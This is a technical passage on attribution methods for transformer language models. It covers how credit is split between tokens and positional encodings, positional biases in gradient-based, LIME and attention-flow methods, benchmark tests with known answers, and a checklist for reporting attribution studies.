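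The grouping problem also applies directly to rotations. The paper notes that the softmax in an ordinary attention head prevents a direct regrouping of its two main products. But no softmax separates a rotation from its query or key, so the score can take either of two forms:

$$(R_iq)\cdot(R_jk)=q\cdot(R_{j-i}k).$$

$R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, $q$ is the query and $k$ is the key. On the left, the rotated query and rotated key each receive half of the score's credit, and each passes half of that to its rotation, so position receives ½ in total. On the right, the query receives ½, and the rotated key passes ¼ to the rotation and ¼ to the key, so position receives ¼, although the model is the same. The credit given to rotary position therefore depends on how someone writes the formula.

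A user could take the token credits from the value path and measure the effect of position by editing keys, but the two results would not always add up to the effect of changing both. Suppose a head gives a token half of its attention and the token's value is 1, while the other tokens contribute nothing. Raising the attention to 0.8 adds 0.3 to the output, and raising the value to 3 adds 1.0. Doing both adds 1.9, which is 0.6 more than the sum of the separate effects. This difference is the interaction, equal to the extra attention of 0.3 times the extra value of 2.

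Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing keys and values together in two sizes of Qwen2.5. Including the interaction between keys and values reduced the prediction error by at least 89% in all six combinations of model, task and layer. Anyone who bases an attribution on such edits should report the interaction separately or state a rule for dividing it.

### Position preferences of attribution methods

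An attribution map can favor certain positions even if the model does not. Kamp and colleagues looked for such preferences by training BERT and ModernBERT on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so that neither the tokens nor their order predicted the label. For each of six attribution methods, they counted how often each position received the most credit and compared the counts with an even spread. The distance between the two is 0 if they match and 1 if they have nothing in common.

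For ModernBERT on random strings of periods and commas, the distance was 0.66 for plain gradients, 0.16 for integrated gradients and 0.07 for LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the input. Plain gradients gave much more credit to the start of the sequence than to the rest, and they differed most from the other methods in five of six combinations of model and dataset. All six methods explained the same trained models, so the models alone can't account for the differences.

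A model trained on random labels may still respond to position, because it kept a preference from its earlier training or picked one up by chance. Kamp and colleagues therefore also measured how much each method differed from the others, and suggested that an unusual method is more likely to be unreliable. But a method also looks unusual if it lacks a preference that several others share. Their own results on the strings of periods and commas include a counterexample, LIME. Only plain gradients differed more from the other methods, yet LIME's top tokens were spread most evenly.

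Two common accuracy tests, one that keeps only the most credited token and one that removes it, didn't detect the position preferences. Both gave every method a score near zero because the models' predictions hardly depended on any token. The six methods didn't include relevance propagation, so the position preferences of AttnLRP and PA-LRP are still unknown.

In *RIFT*, a more recent comparison, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) measured the behavior of three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.2-3B directly. They replaced 12 tokens in each of 576 prompts with others of the same kind, such as one filler word with another, and recorded how much the answer's score changed. The effect was almost unrelated to the token's distance from the answer. Across nine sets of prompts, the rank correlation between closeness and effect ranged from −0.19 to 0.12.

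Three scores based on attention weights gave a very different picture. Attention flow, attention rollout and effective resistance all combine the many routes by which a token can reach the answer through the layers. In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest. The causal mask explains much of this, because earlier tokens have more routes. If $s$ is the token's position, $t$ is the answer's and $L$ is the number of layers, the number of routes is

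$$N(s,t)=\binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}.$$

With 28 layers, the token just before the answer has 28 routes to it, and a token 100 places back has about $3\times10^{27}$. Jin and colleagues replaced all the connection strengths in one version of effective resistance with the same constant, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.98 or more with the original. The original ranking therefore depended almost entirely on the layout of the network rather than on what the model did with the prompt.

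The models may still have depended on position despite the low correlation with distance, because a U-shaped pattern, with strong effects at both ends, can also have a rank correlation near zero. The prompts placed the relevant facts in various locations, and the 12 tokens included more relevant words than a random sample would. When the relevant facts came just before the question, the correlation rose to 0.50. The result covers influence in these prompts and doesn't contradict the U-shaped averages that Herasimchyk and colleagues found in ordinary text.

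### Separating the model's use of position from a method's habit

A test of credit given to a position must move the same evidence between positions and compare the credit with measured effects. Kamp and colleagues built suitable texts by putting three sentences in all six possible orders, so each sentence appeared equally often at the beginning, middle and end. For BERT, the word with the most credit was in the last sentence slightly more often than in the first or second. Finding the cause would require replacing each sentence in each order and recording how the output changes. If the last sentence gets more credit and also has a larger effect, the model relies more on that position. If it gets more credit without a larger effect, the extra credit comes from the attribution method.

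A stricter test uses a change that doesn't affect the output. Shifting all positions by the same amount in a rotary or ALiBi model leaves the output unchanged, so any difference in the attribution map comes from the attribution method. In theory, PA-LRP fails this test for ALiBi, because a shift of 100 can change a positional credit from 2.5 to 52.5. The test needs full numerical precision. Kasa and colleagues found that at reduced precision, changing only the batch size could move up to 56.7 percentage points of predicted probability.

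It also helps to run the method where there is nothing to find, using random labels, random weights or equal connection strengths. If randomizing the model's weights leaves a map's shape unchanged, the map is weak evidence about what the model learned.

### Tests with known answers

In some tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, grammar determines which word should matter. On about 29,000 sentences, Arras and colleagues attributed the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms. They tested ALTI-Logit as well as the two LRP versions. ALTI-Logit freezes attention weights and normalization scales, traces the attention blocks' contributions back to tokens, and gives each feed-forward block at the last position its own entry. The table shows how often the subject was among the two most credited tokens.

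| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP with frozen attention | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Random credits | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2, and AttnLRP is best on Llama. The beginning-of-text token, which acts as a sink, may explain part of this difference. ALTI-Logit gave it a lot of credit in sample sentences from Llama-3.2-1B. If the sink takes one of the top two places, only one is left for the subject. The test then penalizes a method for crediting the sink, even if the sink contributed to the logit. Ranking the tokens again without the sink would show how much this matters.

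The answers a benchmark treats as correct can also be wrong. An earlier version of the benchmark always labeled the first subject in the sentence as correct, even if the verb belonged to another. With the right subjects, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 for GPT-2 small on a related measure, compared with about 0.60 in the earlier version.

The subject is only part of the answer, because the model also needs word order to find it. A test of positional credit could attribute the difference in the model's output between "The keys to the cabinet" and "The cabinet to the keys". Both phrases use the same words, so the difference is known to come from their order.

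### A task that only order decides

A synthetic task could make the correct attribution unambiguous. Each text contains one A, one B and some filler, and the label is positive if A comes before B. The words are the same for both labels, so only their order can determine the label. Suppose a trained model gives a logit of 4 when A comes first and −4 when B does, so that the average over the two orders is 0. When A comes first, an attribution measured relative to that average should give order a credit of 4 and the words a credit of 0.

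A control task would put either A or B at a random place and ask which one is present. The answer doesn't depend on order, so order should receive no credit. If a method reports the same positional share in both tasks, that share reflects the method's own rule for dividing credit. This would be a demanding test for PA-LRP, which applies the same equal-share rule in both tasks.

A decoder might also get the order from the causal mask. To check, one could swap the position indices of A and B without moving the tokens. If the prediction flips, the model gets the order from the encoding. If it stays the same, the mask is the more likely source. The swap makes the indices conflict with the mask, which never happened in training, so an unclear prediction would not show which source the model uses.

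No one appears to have published this test for a method that credits the positional encoding. The closest experiment is in *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025), which averages each token's Shapley credit over many random orders of the text. The average measures the token's value, and the slope of its credit from early to late positions measures how much its position matters. The experiment used 200 sequences of ten tokens. A formula gave seven kinds of token different values, some of which depended on the token's position. OrdShap separated all seven kinds, while the older methods mixed value and position.

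The result is easy to interpret because the formula was known exactly. But the formula served as the model, so the experiment didn't involve a trained transformer. Token identity also mattered, not only position. OrdShap also treats a model as a black box, so it can measure how much order matters but not whether the information about order came from the encoding or the mask.

In the same paper, Hill and colleagues moved sentences within film reviews, and a sentiment classifier's output barely changed. Word order within a sentence can still matter, but a task that depends so little on sentence order is a weak test of positional credit. Three of the four language models in PA-LRP's tests classified film reviews.

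Jin and colleagues tested real language models on a task closer to the ideal. The prompt gives two conflicting values for the same key, and the model must return the first. Swapping the two values changes the correct answer but keeps the same tokens in the prompt. They used the task only to evaluate scores for tokens, but it would work equally well for positional entries.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. It includes the exact output explained, the baseline, what counts as a feature, the axioms the method satisfies, and at least one randomization check. It also includes whether the credits are signed, clipped or rescaled, which would cover PA-LRP's removal of negative values. They regard dependence on a baseline as a fault only if a study doesn't state the baseline or presents its result as the only correct one.

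The basic description has no separate items for which parts the method froze or how much of the output received no credit, and both matter for transformers. The list of axioms may show that a method is incomplete, but not where the missing amount went. The next table adds both items, using the earlier attention head with an output of 4.2 as its example.

| Statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity explained | The whole output, 4.2 |
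| Baseline | None |
| Attribution domain | Two token embeddings (1.5 and 1.6) and their positions (0.6 and −0.2) |
| Frozen parts | Attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Uncredited remainder | 0.7, all from the bias |

In a larger model, the remainder should be split into separate amounts for biases, the softmax, numerical stabilizers and any excluded tokens, because each needs a different fix. The line on frozen parts shows readers what they can't infer from the credits. For example, the first token and its position have a combined credit of 2.1, but hiding the token with an attention mask raises the output by 2.1 instead of lowering it.
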